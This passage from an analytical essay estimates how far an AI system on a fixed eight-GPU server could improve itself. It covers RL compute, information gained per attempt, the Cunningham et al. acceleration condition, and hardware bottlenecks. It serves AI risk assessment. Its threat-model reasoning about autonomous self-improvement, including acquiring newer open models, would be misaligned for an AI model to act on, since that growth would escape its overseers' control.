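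RL budgets of that size are now common among leading developers. R1-Zero's RL stage used 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, and OpenAI increased its RL computing more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent as much on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports second-hand that the coding company Cursor spent more on RL for its Composer 1.5 than had been spent on pretraining the underlying model.

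Ord argues that scaling up RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small part of it. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The gains from RL also require more compute after training. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from writing much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one comparison, and that RL mainly made the extra length useful. A company can buy more GPUs to serve these longer answers, but a fixed server can produce only one thirtieth as many answers when each is 30 times longer. This limits training attempts as well as ordinary work.

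### Longer tasks give fewer verdicts

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord applies the limit of one bit per attempt to long tasks. Late in pretraining, a model can still learn about 3 bits from each token, but in RL on hard mathematics it gets at most one bit from 10,000 tokens or more. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, so each token provides around a millionth as much information as in pretraining.

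On the eight-GPU server, this quickly becomes a limit. Generating one token and training on it takes roughly eight operations per weight, so with a 32-billion-weight model and an assumed 10% utilisation, the server can process about 100 billion tokens in a year. That is enough for 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, about twice as many as R1-Zero made. If each attempt takes a million tokens, it is enough for 100,000 attempts, which give at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

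Twelve kilobytes is probably more than enough to make an existing ability reliable, judging by TinyLoRA's 26 bytes. But it is far less than a textbook contains, so a system that needs a new body of knowledge would do better to train on text.

Ord says that these are upper limits and that richer rewards could raise them. Some bits are also worth more than others, since knowing that a program failed is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. He suspects that the shortage of information will limit breadth, so that RL would produce great skill at the trained tasks but fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere than pretraining did.

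### Whether one gain helps to find the next

A training loop on mathematics problems makes a model better at mathematics. For the gains to compound, the loop must also improve the model's AI research skills, or at least preserve them, and it may do neither. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

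They attribute the losses to the same narrowing of approaches that can lower pass@k, and say it does the most harm on tasks that resemble the training problems but need a different strategy. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those approaches were new, because some would surely have turned up in a larger sample.

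Training can widen the range of problems a model solves. On BoxNet, a generated puzzle that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues found that whether the range grows or shrinks depends on the starting model, the training data and the test, so a system would have to test a wide range of skills after each round of training, which would use some of its compute.

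The closed loops covered earlier mostly levelled off, and the agents in PostTrainBench trained other, weaker models. There is better evidence that models from large developers are becoming more useful for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made in research projects. Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But Anthropic used far more than eight GPUs to make Mythos Preview.

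### The dispute over software-only acceleration

At a much larger scale, researchers have debated whether AI research could speed itself up without new hardware. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued that it might. Once AI systems can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If every doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The usual objection is that researchers also need chips for experiments, and that more ideas don't help much without the chips to test them.

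Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers writing in September 2026, turned the question into a condition that measurements could settle. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same result with half the training compute. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.

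The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The factor $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the rise in that score when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, and is roughly 6.5 points based on data from Epoch AI. The remaining factor, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Given the other values, it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

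Nobody has measured that factor directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point ($1.09^{16}\approx 4$). That is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are probably not yet strong enough, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

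They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and the threshold depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has estimated that efficiency grows tenfold each year, counting every part of training. With that number and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, just below the rough estimate of 9%. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 42%. The calculation helps show what researchers need to measure, but it can't yet rule acceleration in or out.

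### Why experiments tie progress to hardware

OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI researchers can't replace those experiments with careful thought, a fixed number of chips will limit their progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

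Some improvements also pay off only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing available for training. With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the system gets more chips. Real training isn't this strict, but on a server that can't grow, any tendency in this direction lowers the value of better algorithms.

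Progress can also stall when AI is good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that take equal time, and the system makes one of them ten times faster. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster, and it can never become more than twice as fast unless the other process also speeds up. Some parts also have a fixed limit. A program that already uses 40% of the chips' capacity can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better code, while an RL program at 10% could in principle gain a factor of ten. That would be a substantial improvement for the eight-GPU system, which could easily check it by timing the program, but the system could make this gain only once.

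### Catching up and moving ahead

The system can improve more cheaply by using methods other people have published, because it doesn't have to pay for the experiments behind them. The table takes the efficiency estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues and applies them to the eight-GPU server. It shows how many years of progress would close the 200-fold gap between the server's compute over a year and the compute originally used to train GPT-4. It also shows how many ECI points the system would gain each year from the same progress without new chips.

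| Efficiency estimate | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5× | 13 | 3 |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5× | 5.8 | 6 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3× | 4.8 | 7 |
| All of training | 3.5× | 4.2 | 8 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.3 | 15 |

If progress is counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a year of training on the server would have been enough to match GPT-4 by mid-2025 at the highest estimated rate, but not until 2036 at the lowest. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover only pretraining and others include everything done afterwards. The lower rates may be more relevant to pretraining on the server, because eight GPUs are a small-scale system. The conversion to ECI points assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

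These rates describe catching up with a level that others have already reached. The system would have the same advantages as the agents in PostTrainBench, including published methods and stronger models to copy. Often it wouldn't need to train at all, because it could download a newer open model that fits in its memory. Thousands of researchers with far more computing power produced the progress in the table, so the figures don't measure how fast the system could advance on its own.

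To improve on published methods, the system would have to run its own experiments. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have about 7,000 GPU-hours a year for final training runs, less than half of one ScaleRL comparison run. Repeating the whole ScaleRL study would take it almost six years, even if H100s were as fast as GB200s.

A system that will never have more than eight GPUs would have one advantage over a large developer, in that it would only have to find out what works best on eight. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look best with little compute can fall behind when there is much more, so a large developer has to test its ideas at great expense before relying on them.
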